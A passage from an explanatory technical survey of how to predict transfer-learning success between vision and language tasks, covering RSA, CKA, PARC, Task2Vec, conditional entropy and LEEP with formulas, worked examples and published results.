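| Scene classification | 65.3% |
| Occlusion edges | 65.0% |
| Semantic segmentation (indoor) | 64.9% |
| Autoencoder (reproducing the input image) | 59.0% |
| Vanishing points | 58.9% |
| Random weights, same encoder | 60.8% |

The top four sources lie within half a point of one another, and the bottom two did worse than random weights. RSA was therefore useful for avoiding bad sources, but its ranking of the good ones hardly mattered. Dwivedi and Roig were surprised that the indoor segmentation network was not the best source for segmentation, but it trailed the best by only 0.4 points. Earlier work had reached 64.8% with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, so an engineer who used that default would have lost very little.

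### One score for both directions

RSA gives a pair of tasks the same score whichever is the source, although Taskonomy found that surface normals help depth more than depth helps normals. Dwivedi and Roig reply that this doesn't matter for ranking, because a ranking only compares sources for the same target. Suppose the similarity is 0.6 between normals and depth, 0.5 between depth and edges, and 0.7 between normals and edges. Then normals rank first as a source for depth, but depth ranks second as a source for normals, behind edges.

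A symmetric similarity score can rank task B high as a source for task A while ranking A low as a source for B, but it can't reproduce every set of rankings. Suppose the best source for A is B, the best for B is C, and the best for C is A. No symmetric score fits, because the similarity of A and B would have to be greater than that of A and C, which would have to be greater than that of B and C, which would have to be greater than that of A and B.

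### The cost of a trained target model

RSA requires first training a network on the new task, which is the step that transfer was supposed to make easier. Dwivedi and Roig argue that a small or partly trained network is enough. They trained encoders with only a few layers for 14 tasks, on 10,048 images of a single building, and used each one to rank the Taskonomy networks. These rankings had an average Pearson correlation of 0.84 with those from the full-size networks. The correlation was above 0.97 for most 2D tasks and lower, but still above 0.77, for 3D tasks.

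On Pascal VOC, the source rankings from a small encoder and a full-size one correlated at 0.95. Rankings from a network one tenth of the way through training correlated at 0.88 with those from the finished network, and from halfway onward the correlation stayed above 0.99. The small encoder segmented poorly, with an mIoU of 40.7%, but the useful sources were still near the top of its ranking.

Most of these figures compare one similarity ranking with another. They show that a target network that takes little compute to train gives nearly the same ranking as one that takes much more, but the evidence that the ranking is correct still comes from the 17 Taskonomy tasks and the one Pascal VOC target.

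Comparing trained networks can take far less computing than transferring between them. Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *Duality Diagram Similarity* that comparing all 17 tasks by RSA took 78 seconds, and estimate that the matching Taskonomy transfers took 16 million seconds, or about six months on one GPU. The 78 seconds exclude training the 17 networks, which already existed. For a new target, one training run replaces a transfer from each source in the pool, so the saving grows with the number of sources and is larger when the target network can be small.

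RSA does not reduce the number of labels needed. The small Pascal VOC network learned from the full training set of 10,582 labelled images. With only a few hundred labels, when a good source is most valuable, the target network might learn features too poor for a useful comparison.

Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman (2021), in *Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning*, found that the choice of target network can matter a great deal. Their pool had 32 image classifiers, built from four network designs and eight source datasets, and they fine-tuned them on six target datasets, for 168 transfers in all. The average Pearson correlation between RSA's scores and final accuracy depended on the target network:

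| Design of the target network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.36 |
| AlexNet | −0.01 |

Networks of the same design probably have similar features, so an AlexNet target network may favour AlexNet sources whether or not they transfer well. Dwivedi and Roig's sources all had the same design, so their tests could not reveal this bias. When Bolya and colleagues gave each source a target network of its own design, the correlation was only 0.05. A target network that takes little compute to train therefore seems safe when the sources are alike, but in a mixed pool it should have the best design available. Training the ResNet-50 took three hours per target.

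### Other ways to measure similarity

RSA is one of many ways to compare two sets of features. Dwivedi and colleagues described a whole family of them with the formula

S = g( f(X′), f(Y′) )

where X′ and Y′ are the two networks' features after some normalisation, f compares the images in pairs, and g compares the two resulting tables. In RSA, f is 1 minus Pearson correlation and g is Spearman correlation. Another member is centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of network similarity. In its linear form, f multiplies the features of two images together and adds up the products. After centring the tables, which removes their averages, CKA takes the cosine between them:

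CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

with K and L the centred tables and each sum running over all pairs of images.

They tried six normalisations with six versions of f on the 17 Taskonomy tasks. RSA's Spearman correlation with the measured rankings was 0.77, and the best combination reached 0.86. Z-scoring the features (subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation) helped most, because it keeps features with large values from dominating the rest. The 0.86 is somewhat inflated, since they chose the best of 36 combinations on the same tasks they used to report the result. But after z-scoring, all six versions of f scored at least 0.84, so the improvement does not depend on a lucky choice.

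The choice of images also affected how well f predicted transfer. For segmentation on Pascal VOC, the best-performing version of f correlated with measured transfer at 0.77 with images from Pascal VOC, 0.58 with Taskonomy images and 0.52 with NYUv2 images. Two hundred images were enough, but they should come from the target task's dataset.

Dwivedi and colleagues also used the method to choose which layer of a network to transfer from. In an ImageNet classifier, the first block of layers was most similar to networks trained on 2D tasks, the third to those trained on 3D tasks and the fourth to those trained on semantic tasks. Training new heads on each block for Pascal VOC tasks confirmed the pattern. The first block worked best for edge detection and the third for surface normals, while segmentation reached an mIoU of 67.0% from the fourth block and only 25.7% from the first.

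Transfer can work well even when the similarity score is low, because a new head can undo some of the differences that RSA and CKA count. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a fitted linear map between two networks can absorb changes that affect both measures. If one network contains ten copies of a feature and another contains one, a new head gets the same information from either, but the copies change the RSA and CKA scores.

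Comparing only close neighbours may work better. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, list the ten images or texts nearest to each example in each of two models and measure the share that appears in both lists. They trained 72 pairings of a vision model with a language model to match photographs with captions. The overlap before this training had a correlation of 0.84 with success on one caption dataset, Flickr30k, against 0.63 for CKA. For 392 merges, which combine the weights of two fine-tuned models into one model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.25. Both tests involve joining two models, so the result may not carry over to choosing a source for a target.

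All these measures rest on the assumption that related tasks produce similar features. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) tested this assumption on networks that had each learned one of 16 mathematical tasks. CKA averaged 0.14 for the eight pairs of tasks designed to be related and 0.09 for the other 112. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but it is small.

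### PARC: labels in place of the target network

Bolya and colleagues removed the need for a target network by comparing the source's features with the target's labels. Their score, PARC, builds two tables from the same target images:

D_features(i, j) = 1 − ρ(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))

D_labels(i, j) = 1 − ρ(g(yᵢ), g(yⱼ))

f(xᵢ) is the source network's features for image i, and g turns the label yᵢ into a list of numbers, which for classification has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. PARC is the Spearman correlation between the two tables over all pairs of images.

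With C classes, D_labels is 0 for two images of the same class and C/(C − 1) for two images of different classes. PARC therefore measures whether a network's representations of images from the same class are more alike than those of images from different classes. For the two kitchens and two bedrooms above, the label table has 0 for the two same-room pairs and 2 for the other four. The same-room pairs have the two lowest ranks in both network A and network B, so both networks score 0.83, which is the highest score possible here because the labels contain ties. The labels put all dog breeds equally far apart, whereas a trained target network might place two breeds of terrier closer together than a terrier and a husky.

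On its own, PARC did worse than two simple baselines in the 168 transfers. One was the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar other image. The other was the accuracy of a logistic classifier, a linear model trained on half of a 500-image sample and tested on the rest. Bolya and colleagues then compressed each network's features to 32 numbers, because the network designs differed in feature length, and added a term for the number of layers in the source network, because deeper networks can change more during fine-tuning.

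| Estimator | Correlation as published | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| PARC | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| RSA with a ResNet-50 target network | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour (depth term only) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Logistic classifier (depth term only) | 0.62 | 0.69 |

PARC ranked first, beating the logistic classifier by 0.01, but the adjustments had added 0.17 to its score. Depth is also a crude stand-in for how fine-tuning will change a network. *LEAD* (2025) argues more broadly that RSA and duality diagram similarity treat a network's outputs as static, and so predict less well when fine-tuning changes the network a lot.

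On a more varied pool, which added 33 models downloaded from the internet and had 423 transfers, PARC's correlation fell to 0.52, and the adjusted versions of RSA and nearest neighbour were within 0.02 of that. PARC can also handle targets other than classification if g summarises the labels, for example by the share of the image that each class covers. For object detection its correlation was 0.92, against 0.96 for RSA with a detector that took 12 hours to train, but that test had only six transfers.

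Later results for PARC vary widely by target. Across 12 datasets in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025), its scores ranged from 0.01 on aircraft to 0.81 on CIFAR-100. In the source-selection test of *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024), PARC was statistically tied with the best-ranked method.

### Task2Vec: describing a task by the filters it uses

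Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, kept a network in the comparison but used the same one for every task. This "probe network" is a 34-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. For each task, they train only a new head on top of it, which is quick, and then measure how much the task's predictions depend on each part of the network. The measure is the Fisher information matrix:

F = E[ ∇ log p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x)ᵀ ]

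The gradient ∇ gives the rate at which log p(y | x) changes with each weight, and E is the average over the task's images x, with labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. A weight's entry on the diagonal of F is large if small changes to the weight alter the predictions a lot. For a yes-or-no classifier with one weight and one input x, the entry is p(1 − p)x², where p is the predicted probability of "yes". This is 0.25x² at p = 0.5 and about 0.01x² at p = 0.99. Images near the boundary between classes therefore contribute most to F, and hard tasks tend to have larger entries than easy ones.

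Achille and colleagues keep only the diagonal and average it within each filter, which leaves one number per filter. These numbers form the task's embedding, whose length doesn't depend on the number of classes. The embedding can also separate tasks that share the same images. In their experiments, describing clothing tasks by the average features of their images put all the tasks in one cluster, while Task2Vec put recognising jeans close to recognising denim.

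The distance between tasks a and b uses the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists:

d_sym(a, b) = d_cos( Fₐ/(Fₐ + F_b), F_b/(Fₐ + F_b) )

with the division done filter by filter, so that filters with large values do not dominate. This distance is symmetric, like RSA, and it made poor choices of source, because a network trained on a very similar but easy task may have learned little. The second version gives credit to complex sources:

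d_asym(a → b) = d_sym(a, b) − α · d_sym(a, t₀)

Here t₀ is the embedding of a trivial task, and α was 0.15. Suppose source 1 is at distance 0.10 from the target and 0.20 from the trivial task, while source 2 is at distance 0.15 from the target and 0.80 from the trivial task. Their scores are 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07 and 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03. Lower scores are better, so source 2 ranks higher although it is less similar to the target.

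The main test used a pool of networks, each fine-tuned on one task or a few related ones, and trained linear classifiers on their frozen features for 50 target tasks. The table shows how much higher the error was than with the best network in the pool. The first column covers species classification tasks, and the second adds clothing tasks.

| Way of choosing the source | Species | Species and clothing |
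|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +60% | +112% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | +30% | +76% |
| Task2Vec, symmetric | +43% | +40% |
| Task2Vec, asymmetric | +10% | +29% |

On the species tasks, choosing a source by the symmetric distance did worse than always using the ImageNet network. Correcting the distance for complexity made it clearly better than that baseline. This is direct evidence that a symmetric distance can rank sources badly, at least when some sources come from much easier tasks than others.

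Task2Vec is source-dependent because it needs labelled data from the source task to embed that task. It does not take the source network into account, so two networks trained on the same data get the same score. An extension, Model2Vec, learns a correction for each network from measured transfers, and it reduced the two figures in the last row to 7% and 28%. Task2Vec's results also depend on the probe network, as RSA's did on the target network. With VGG-13, an older design, the choice made with the asymmetric distance on the species tasks was 38% worse than the best.

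*Fishers for Free* (2025) used the same embedding to choose which extra task to train a language model on before the target, but replaced the Fisher information with running averages of squared gradients that the training algorithm already keeps. These averages ranked the best extra task higher than the exact calculation did, and both methods beat the simple rule of choosing the largest dataset.

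### When two tasks have the same features

RSA, PARC and Task2Vec all need the target's labels in some form, and *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a result that helps explain why. If one frozen model processes the same inputs for two tasks, its features are identical, so any score based on features alone will treat the tasks as the same. But training the head on one example changes its weights by the product of the features and the prediction error, which depends on the labels. If the tasks share no labels, their errors fall on different outputs, and training on one doesn't change the weights that the other uses.

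Sweeney tested this on a language model by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the words that stood for each label. Scores based on features alone identified the best source 20% of the time, which is chance. A score that combines features with errors identified it 66.7% of the time. On 100 text domains that differed in more natural ways, feature-only scores were competitive. The proof covers only updates to a shared head, so it does not show how well features predict transfer when the engineer trains a new head.

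Comparing features without labels can still be useful when the datasets differ mainly in their inputs. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) used this approach to choose a source dataset for predicting the paths of moving agents. The sources it chose came closer to the best source than those chosen by average speed or dataset size, but only for models used on the target without further training.

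Similarity between text embeddings wrongly predicted which training would help more on mathematical problems. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) trained five language models on problems that shared either a topic or a solution method with the target problems. The same-topic problems had embeddings closer to the targets, with an average similarity to the nearest source problem of 0.74 against 0.71 for the same-method problems, but training on the same-method problems helped more.

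## Conditional entropy: predicting transfer from labels alone

RSA, PARC and Task2Vec all need at least one trained network, but the estimator from Tran and colleagues needs only the labels. It takes two classification tasks that label the same inputs and measures how uncertain the target label remains once the source label is known. The calculation takes two passes through the training labels. It took less than a second on an ordinary processor when the source labels were the more than 10,000 identities in CelebA.

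### Counting two sets of labels

Suppose 100 photographs each have a source label z and a target label y, both yes-or-no. The first step is to count how often each pair of labels occurs.

| | y = 1 | y = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| z = 0 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The target label is 1 for 80% of the photographs with z = 1 and for 10% of those with z = 0. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no label that has the value 1 for a share p of the examples is its entropy,

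H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 when the label is certain and reaches its maximum, log 2 or 0.69, when the two values are equally common. It is 0.50 in the first row of the table and 0.33 in the second. The conditional entropy is the average over the rows, weighted by the number of photographs in each:

H(Y|Z) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.41

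For any number of labels the formula is

H(Y|Z) = −Σ P̂(y, z) log P̂(y | z)

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels. P̂(y, z) is the share of examples with that pair, and P̂(y | z) is the share with target label y among the examples with source label z.

Of the 100 photographs, 45 have y = 1, so the uncertainty without the source label, H(Y), is 0.69 nats. Knowing the source label reduces this by 0.28 nats, which is the mutual information, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

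The conditional entropy is 0 if each source label always comes with the same target label. If the source label is constant, or unrelated to the target, nothing is gained from knowing it and H(Y|Z) equals H(Y). (Tran and colleagues print 4 log 2 for a toy case with a constant source and a yes-or-no target, but their own formula can't exceed log 2 there.)

Unlike an RSA score, conditional entropy depends on the direction of transfer. In CelebA, knowing a person's identity leaves only 0.017 nats of uncertainty about whether the attribute "male" applies. Knowing that it applies still leaves thousands of possible people, or about 8.6 nats of uncertainty if everyone had the same number of photographs.

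However, the asymmetry of conditional entropy does not affect source model selection. For a given target, H(Y) is the same for every source, so the source with the lowest conditional entropy also has the highest mutual information with the target. Because mutual information is symmetric, ranking sources by conditional entropy has the same limits as ranking them by RSA or any other symmetric score.

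### A floor for the transferred model

Tran and colleagues proved that conditional entropy limits how badly a frozen-feature transfer can go:

l_Y ≥ l_Z − H(Y|Z)

Here l_Z is the source model's log-likelihood on the source labels, and l_Y is the transferred model's log-likelihood on the target labels.

The proof builds one particular head by hand and shows that it already reaches the floor. This head takes the source model's probabilities for the source labels and converts them with the table of counts:

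p̄(y | x) = Σ P̂(y | z) · P(z | x), summed over the source labels z

If the source model gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of z = 1, the constructed head gives y = 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

1. The trained head is the best in a set of heads that includes the constructed one, so l_Y is at least the log-likelihood of the constructed head.
2. That log-likelihood is (1/n) Σ log( Σ P̂(yᵢ | z) · P(z | xᵢ) ), where the inner sum runs over the source labels z.
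3. No term of the inner sum is negative, so dropping terms can only make it smaller. Keeping only the term for the photograph's true source label zᵢ leaves (1/n) Σ log( P̂(yᵢ | zᵢ) · P(zᵢ | xᵢ) ).
4. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which gives (1/n) Σ log P̂(yᵢ | zᵢ) + (1/n) Σ log P(zᵢ | xᵢ).
5. The second part is l_Z by definition. The first is −H(Y|Z). In the example it is (40 log 0.8 + 10 log 0.2 + 5 log 0.1 + 45 log 0.9)/100 = −0.41.

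If the source model in the example has a log-likelihood of −0.2, the transferred model must reach at least −0.2 − 0.41 = −0.61, a loss of at most 0.61. This is a weak guarantee for two tasks whose labels agree on 85 photographs out of 100. A predictor that ignored the photographs and always gave y = 1 a probability of 45% would have a loss of 0.69. In general, the guarantee is better than this predictor's loss only if the source model's loss is smaller than the mutual information, here 0.28. With a source loss of 0.3, the theorem would guarantee only a loss of at most 0.71, which is worse than ignoring the photographs.

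Real transfers usually do much better than the floor, because the constructed head uses only the source model's answers, while a trained head can use all of the model's features. For the "Smiling" label, for example, knowing a person's identity reduces the uncertainty from 0.69 to 0.52 nats. By Fano's inequality, a rule based on identity alone could therefore be right for at most about 79% of the photographs. The transferred face recogniser reached 90.9%, so its features evidently carried information about expressions that identity did not.

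The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Both tasks label the same inputs, since otherwise there are no pairs of labels to count.
- The features stay frozen. The theorem does not cover fine-tuning.
- Training finds the best head, and the constructed head is among the candidates. An engineer can guarantee the second condition by comparing the trained head with the constructed one and keeping the better. The source model can be any model at all, because the proof never uses the fact that its training succeeded.
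- The log-likelihoods are those of the training examples. Tran and colleagues assume that the models do not overfit, so that a good training log-likelihood goes with good test accuracy. They add that a stronger assumption would extend the result to the expected log-likelihood on new examples, with some probability.

### Tests on 437 attributes

The main experiment used yes-or-no attributes from three image collections: 40 face attributes from CelebA, 85 animal attributes from Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), and 312 bird attributes from Caltech-UCSD Birds 200 (CUB). Tran and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on a source attribute, froze it, and trained a linear support vector machine on its features for each of the other attributes in the same collection. For every source attribute they report, conditional entropy had a strong and statistically significant positive correlation with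 the error on test images.

These experiments go beyond the theorem because they measure test error and use a support vector machine, which minimises a different loss from cross-entropy. The correlation therefore supports conditional entropy as a practical estimator, independently of the theorem's floor.

The face-recognition study fits the theorem even less closely. Tran and colleagues removed everyone who appears in CelebA from the recogniser's training data, so the network never learned the identities used as source labels. The estimate treats face recognition as one task whichever people it covers, which seems reasonable, and the estimator still ordered the targets well. The table gives the entropy of 12 attributes, their conditional entropy given the person's identity, and the result of the transfer. The last column compares the transferred recogniser with a network trained for the attribute,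 in percentage points.

| Attribute | H(Y) | H(Y given identity) | Transferred accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.679 | 0.017 | 99.2% | +0.7 |
| Bald | 0.107 | 0.026 | 99.1% | +0.1 |
| Grey hair | 0.174 | 0.052 | 98.1% | +0.1 |
| Moustache | 0.173 | 0.062 | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Double chin | 0.189 | 0.083 | 96.3% | +0.4 |
| Wearing lipstick | 0.692 | 0.202 | 94.0% | +0.5 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.667 | 0.270 | 89.7% | −1.9 |
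| Attractive | 0.693 | 0.361 | 82.0% | −0.3 |
| Wavy hair | 0.627 | 0.381 | 80.0% | −4.2 |
| High cheekbones | 0.689 | 0.476 | 85.9% | −1.9 |
| Smiling | 0.693 | 0.521 | 90.9% | −2.4 |
| Mouth open | 0.693 | 0.551 | 90.1% | −4.2 |

Averaged over all 40 attributes, the transferred recogniser reached 90.2%, against 91.1% for the dedicated networks and 92.6% for the best published system. Earlier researchers had used their knowledge of faces to separate the attributes of a person from those of an expression. Conditional entropy produced much the same division from the labels.

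### Label entropy as a measure of difficulty

The theorem also gives an estimate of how hard a task is without any transfer. Take as the source a trivial task in which every image has the same label. A model can solve it perfectly, so l_Z is 0, and a constant label carries no information, so H(Y|Z) is simply H(Y). The theorem then gives

best achievable loss on Y ≤ H(Y)

and Tran and colleagues use H(Y) as their measure of hardness. It is the loss of a predictor that ignores the image and always gives each label its overall share.

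In all three collections, this hardness correlated significantly with the test error of the dedicated networks (p < 0.001). The relationship also roughly held for tasks with three labels. Sorting hair into straight, wavy and other had a hardness of 1.04, and the network reached 71.3% accuracy. Sorting faces by goatee, beard or neither had a hardness of 0.56, and the network reached 93.7%.

Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because tasks with rare labels, such as "bald", have low errors almost automatically. Tasks whose labels are evenly split all get the maximum hardness of 0.693, however well a network can learn them. "Smiling" and "attractive" both have this score, yet the dedicated networks reached 93.3% accuracy on "smiling" and 82.3% on "attractive". "Male" has a hardness of 0.679, nearly the maximum, and a dedicated network got it right 98.5% of the time. Tran and colleagues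 acknowledge that H(Y) ignores the input and is only an approximation.

### Easy targets or useful sources

The same problem affects the estimator itself. The main experiment fixes the source and varies the target, and in that setting

H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z)

has two ways to be small. The source may carry a lot of information about the target, or the target may have had little uncertainty to begin with.

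Suppose the 100 photographs in the first example also have a second target label, which is independent of z and equals 1 for only five of them. Its conditional entropy is the same as its entropy, 0.20, so the estimator ranks it as a better target than the first, which has a conditional entropy of 0.41. This ranking predicts accuracy correctly, since always answering "no" is correct for 95 photographs and guessing y from z in the first task is correct for 85, but the source contributes nothing to the second target.

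"Bald", for example, has the second-lowest conditional entropy of the 40 attributes, mainly because baldness is rare in the photographs. Knowing who is in a photograph removes only 0.08 nats of uncertainty about "bald", about half the 0.17 nats it removes for "smiling", which has the second-highest conditional entropy. The same is largely true of "moustache". A program that always answered "no" would score nearly 96%, and the transferred recogniser scored 96.8%.

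Later tests confirmed that label counts explain much of the estimator's success on targets with different numbers of classes. Most pairs of datasets do not share inputs, so these tests run the source model on the target images and use its most probable source label for each image as z, as Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) describe in *LEEP*. Reversing the sign, so that a higher score is better, gives negative conditional entropy, or NCE. When *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* made target tasks by removing classes from three datasets, NCE had an average weighted Kendall correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Preferring the task with fewer classes also scored 0.98. Across 12 separate target datasets and four sources, NCE scored 0.59 and the class count 0.55. Agostinelli and colleagues concluded from similar results that targets with varying numbers of classes are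 unsuitable for testing estimators.

Ibrahim and colleagues found the same weakness when they kept two classes and changed only the balance between them. NCE rose as the classes became more unbalanced, although unbalanced data are usually harder to learn from. Plain accuracy also rises with imbalance, so testing NCE against it would have hidden the fault.

Their remedy is to divide by the target's entropy:

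normalised NCE = 1 − H(Y|Z)/H(Y)

Normalised NCE is the share of the target's uncertainty that the source label removes, 76% for "bald" and 25% for "smiling". It does not predict transfer reliably. On tasks with 2 to 100 classes, plain NCE had a correlation of −0.95 with relative accuracy for both source networks tested. Normalising raised it to 0.66 for VGG19, but only to −0.74 for ResNet50.

Target difficulty is not the whole explanation, though. Tran and colleagues found that the gap between the transferred recogniser and the dedicated networks widened as conditional entropy rose. For the ten attributes with the lowest conditional entropy, the transferred recogniser's accuracy was 0.35 points higher on average. For the next ten it was 0.8 points lower, and for the five with the highest conditional entropy it was 2.6 points lower. If the estimator measured only target difficulty, there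 would be no obvious reason for the gap to widen, because difficulty affects the dedicated networks as well.

Rare attributes weaken this evidence somewhat, because both networks score close to 100% on them, which leaves little room for a large gap. The eight attributes in the table with an entropy above 0.6 avoid this problem, because each answer applies to at least about a third of the photographs. Among these eight, low conditional entropy has a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the difference from the dedicated network, but only 0.36 with the transferred accuracy itself. When attributes are about equally common, conditional entropy therefore seems to track what the source adds more closely than it tracks final accuracy. However, eight attributes is a small sample, and the recogniser was a much deeper network than the dedicated ones.

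Ibrahim and colleagues also ran tests in which H(Y) was fixed. They drew 50 sets of five classes from CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10, with 50 images per class, and trained only a new head on each set. The correlation between NCE and accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.67, depending on the dataset and the source network. For pairs of classes with a fixed imbalance of five to one, it was between 0.56 and 0.75. These correlations are respectable but well below the 0.98 that NCE reaches when the number of classes varies. Some of the remaining correlation may still come from the difficulty of the target task, since five classes that look alike are hard to separate with any source network.

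Fixing the target removes that doubt. Work on language had already tried this by training jointly on a main task and an auxiliary one. Bjerva (2017), in *Will my auxiliary tagging task help?*, argued from experiments on 39 languages that the auxiliary task's label distribution is not enough to predict whether it will help, and that the joint distribution of the two tasks' labels explains far more. *Multitask and Multilingual Modelling for Lexical Analysis* (2018) reports the same for part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, verb and so on. The gain from an auxiliary task followed its mutual information with the main task much more closely than its entropy. Entropy alone fails because shuffling a task's labels makes them useless but leaves their entropy unchanged.

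NCE's results are mixed for image classifiers with a fixed target. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* compared 11 network designs, all trained on ImageNet, on each of 12 targets. NCE's weighted Kendall correlation with final accuracy averaged 0.45, but it was −0.66 on a set of aerial photographs. Its correlation with the gain over training the same design from scratch was negative for 11 of the 12 targets.

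### Sources with very many labels

Conditional entropy has another weakness when the source task has many labels. If every training image has its own source label, each source label occurs with only one target label. H(Y|Z) estimated from these counts is therefore 0, as if the source determined the target perfectly. This happens for any target, even one with randomly assigned labels.

The effect shrinks gradually as each source label covers more images. If the target labels are coin tosses, the true conditional entropy is 0.69 nats. With two images per source label, the two tosses agree half the time, and the expected estimate is 0.35. With 20 images per source label, it is about 0.67. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so chance accounts for only about 0.03 nats of each reduction in the face table, which is small even compared with the 0.14 for "mouth open".

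A conditional entropy of 0 can also reflect a real relationship between the labels. The AwA2 collection assigns attributes to animals by species, so every image of a given species has the same attributes. With the species as the source label, H(Y|Z) is 0 for all 85 attributes. A good species classifier would be a good source for all of them, but the zeros would not show which attribute it would transfer to best.

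The theorem handles the spurious cases through its other term, the source log-likelihood. Suppose we randomly split each of the two source labels in the first example into two. The conditional entropy hardly changes. But a model can't predict the random split from a photograph, so its loss on the source task rises by log 2, from 0.2 to 0.89, and the floor drops from −0.61 to about −1.3. If each of the 100 photographs has its own label and the model can't tell the photographs apart, the source loss is log 100, or 4.6, and the floor is −4.6.

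This protection depends on the model being unable to memorise. A large network may memorise the label of each training image, and its training loss will then be close to zero however arbitrary the labels are. The theorem remains true, because features that identify every training image let a head reproduce any target labels on those images, but it does not apply to new photographs.

Tran and colleagues could ignore the source log-likelihood in their experiments because it is the same for every target when the source is fixed. Ranking sources requires this term and therefore a trained network for each source, so labels alone are no longer enough. The term can also give good sources low scores. If a network that chooses among 1,000 classes has a training loss of 1.0, its floor is at most −1.0 for every target. For a yes-or-no target, that is worse than guessing from the label shares, yet networks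 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a common and often successful starting point.

### Tasks that do not share inputs

Conditional entropy requires both tasks to label the same inputs, which rules out most practical transfers. Tran and colleagues list removing this requirement as future work. LEEP replaces the source labels with a source model's predictions on the target data, and OTCE combines conditional entropy with an optimal-transport distance between the source and target images.

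Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, extended the theorem itself. They compare the target with a reference task, such as ImageNet classification, which need not be the task that the network was trained on, because the training data of large models are often unknown. Their proof turns the reference task into something like the target in three steps. It changes how common each reference class is, so that irrelevant classes count for little. It then converts the reference labels into target labels, and finally applies a linear map to the features. The result is

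target loss ≤ re-weighted reference loss + H(target labels | reference labels) + τ · W

where W is the optimal-transport distance that remains between the converted reference data and the target data, and τ limits how fast the loss can change as the features change. The first two terms have the same form as the bound by Tran and colleagues, and the third is the price of using different inputs.

Mehra and colleagues assigned each reference class to a single target class in their experiments. That makes the conditional entropy zero, so the differences between targets come entirely from the reference loss and the distance between the features.

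## LEEP, H-score and LogME: scoring a source model on target data

Unlike conditional entropy, LEEP, H-score and LogME don't require the source and target tasks to share inputs. Each method runs labelled target images through the source network once and measures how well the result fits the labels, without training a network or using source data. LEEP uses the network's output probabilities, while H-score and LogME use its features.

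### LEEP: the source model's answers as soft labels

Suppose a source network classifies photographs as dogs or cats, and the target task is to distinguish wolves from lions. The network was not trained on wolves or lions, but it still assigns each photograph a probability for "dog" and a probability for "cat". LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) uses these probabilities as soft source labels and computes its score in three steps.

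1. Run the network on each target image xᵢ and record θ(xᵢ)_z, the probability it gives to source label z.
2. Estimate how often each target label y goes with each source label z, counting every image in proportion to its probability for z:

P̂(y | z) = Σ θ(xᵢ)_z over the images with label y, divided by Σ θ(xᵢ)_z over all images

3. Predict the target labels through this table, and average the log-probability of the correct ones:

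LEEP = (1/n) Σ log( Σ P̂(yᵢ | z) · θ(xᵢ)_z )

where the inner sum runs over the source labels z.

In a small example of LEEP, a source model with the classes "dog" and "cat" gives two wolves "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two lions 0.3 and 0.1. The "dog" probabilities add up to 1.7 for the wolves and 0.4 for the lions, so P̂(wolf | dog) = 1.7/2.1 = 0.81. The "cat" probabilities add up to 0.3 and 1.6, so P̂(lion | cat) = 1.6/1.9 = 0.84. The first wolf's predicted probability of being a wolf is then 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.74.

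| Photograph | "Dog" probability | Probability given to the correct target label | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.9 | 0.744 | −0.295 |
| Wolf | 0.8 | 0.679 | −0.387 |
| Lion | 0.3 | 0.647 | −0.436 |
| Lion | 0.1 | 0.777 | −0.252 |

The LEEP score is the average of the last column, −0.34. Scores closer to zero are better. A source network that gave all four photographs the same probabilities would score −0.69, or −H(Y), because its table could only repeat the overall shares of wolves and lions. No source can score lower than −H(Y), because the table in step 2 is the result of one round of expectation-maximisation starting from those shares, and this standard fitting algorithm never lowers the likelihood. H(Y) is smaller when a target has few or very unequal classes, so these targets have a higher minimum score. This is one reason why LEEP, like conditional entropy, favours easy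 targets.

### Two bounds, one of which needs a correction

Nguyen and colleagues proved that LEEP never exceeds the log-likelihood of the best new head on frozen features:

LEEP ≤ l(w, k*)

Here w is the frozen part of the network and k* is the best head. The reasoning is the same as for the conditional-entropy bound, with the predictor in step 3 as the constructed head. An ordinary linear head can't always reproduce this predictor, and Nguyen and colleagues did not add it to the candidate heads in their experiments. The lower bound can again be far below what training achieves, since a head trained on the four photographs could separate wolves from lions perfectly, with a log-likelihood close to zero.

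Their second bound puts a floor under LEEP itself. Let zᵢ be the network's most probable source label for image i, the same hard label that NCE uses. The published result is

LEEP ≥ −H(Y|Z) + (1/n) Σ log θ(xᵢ)_zᵢ

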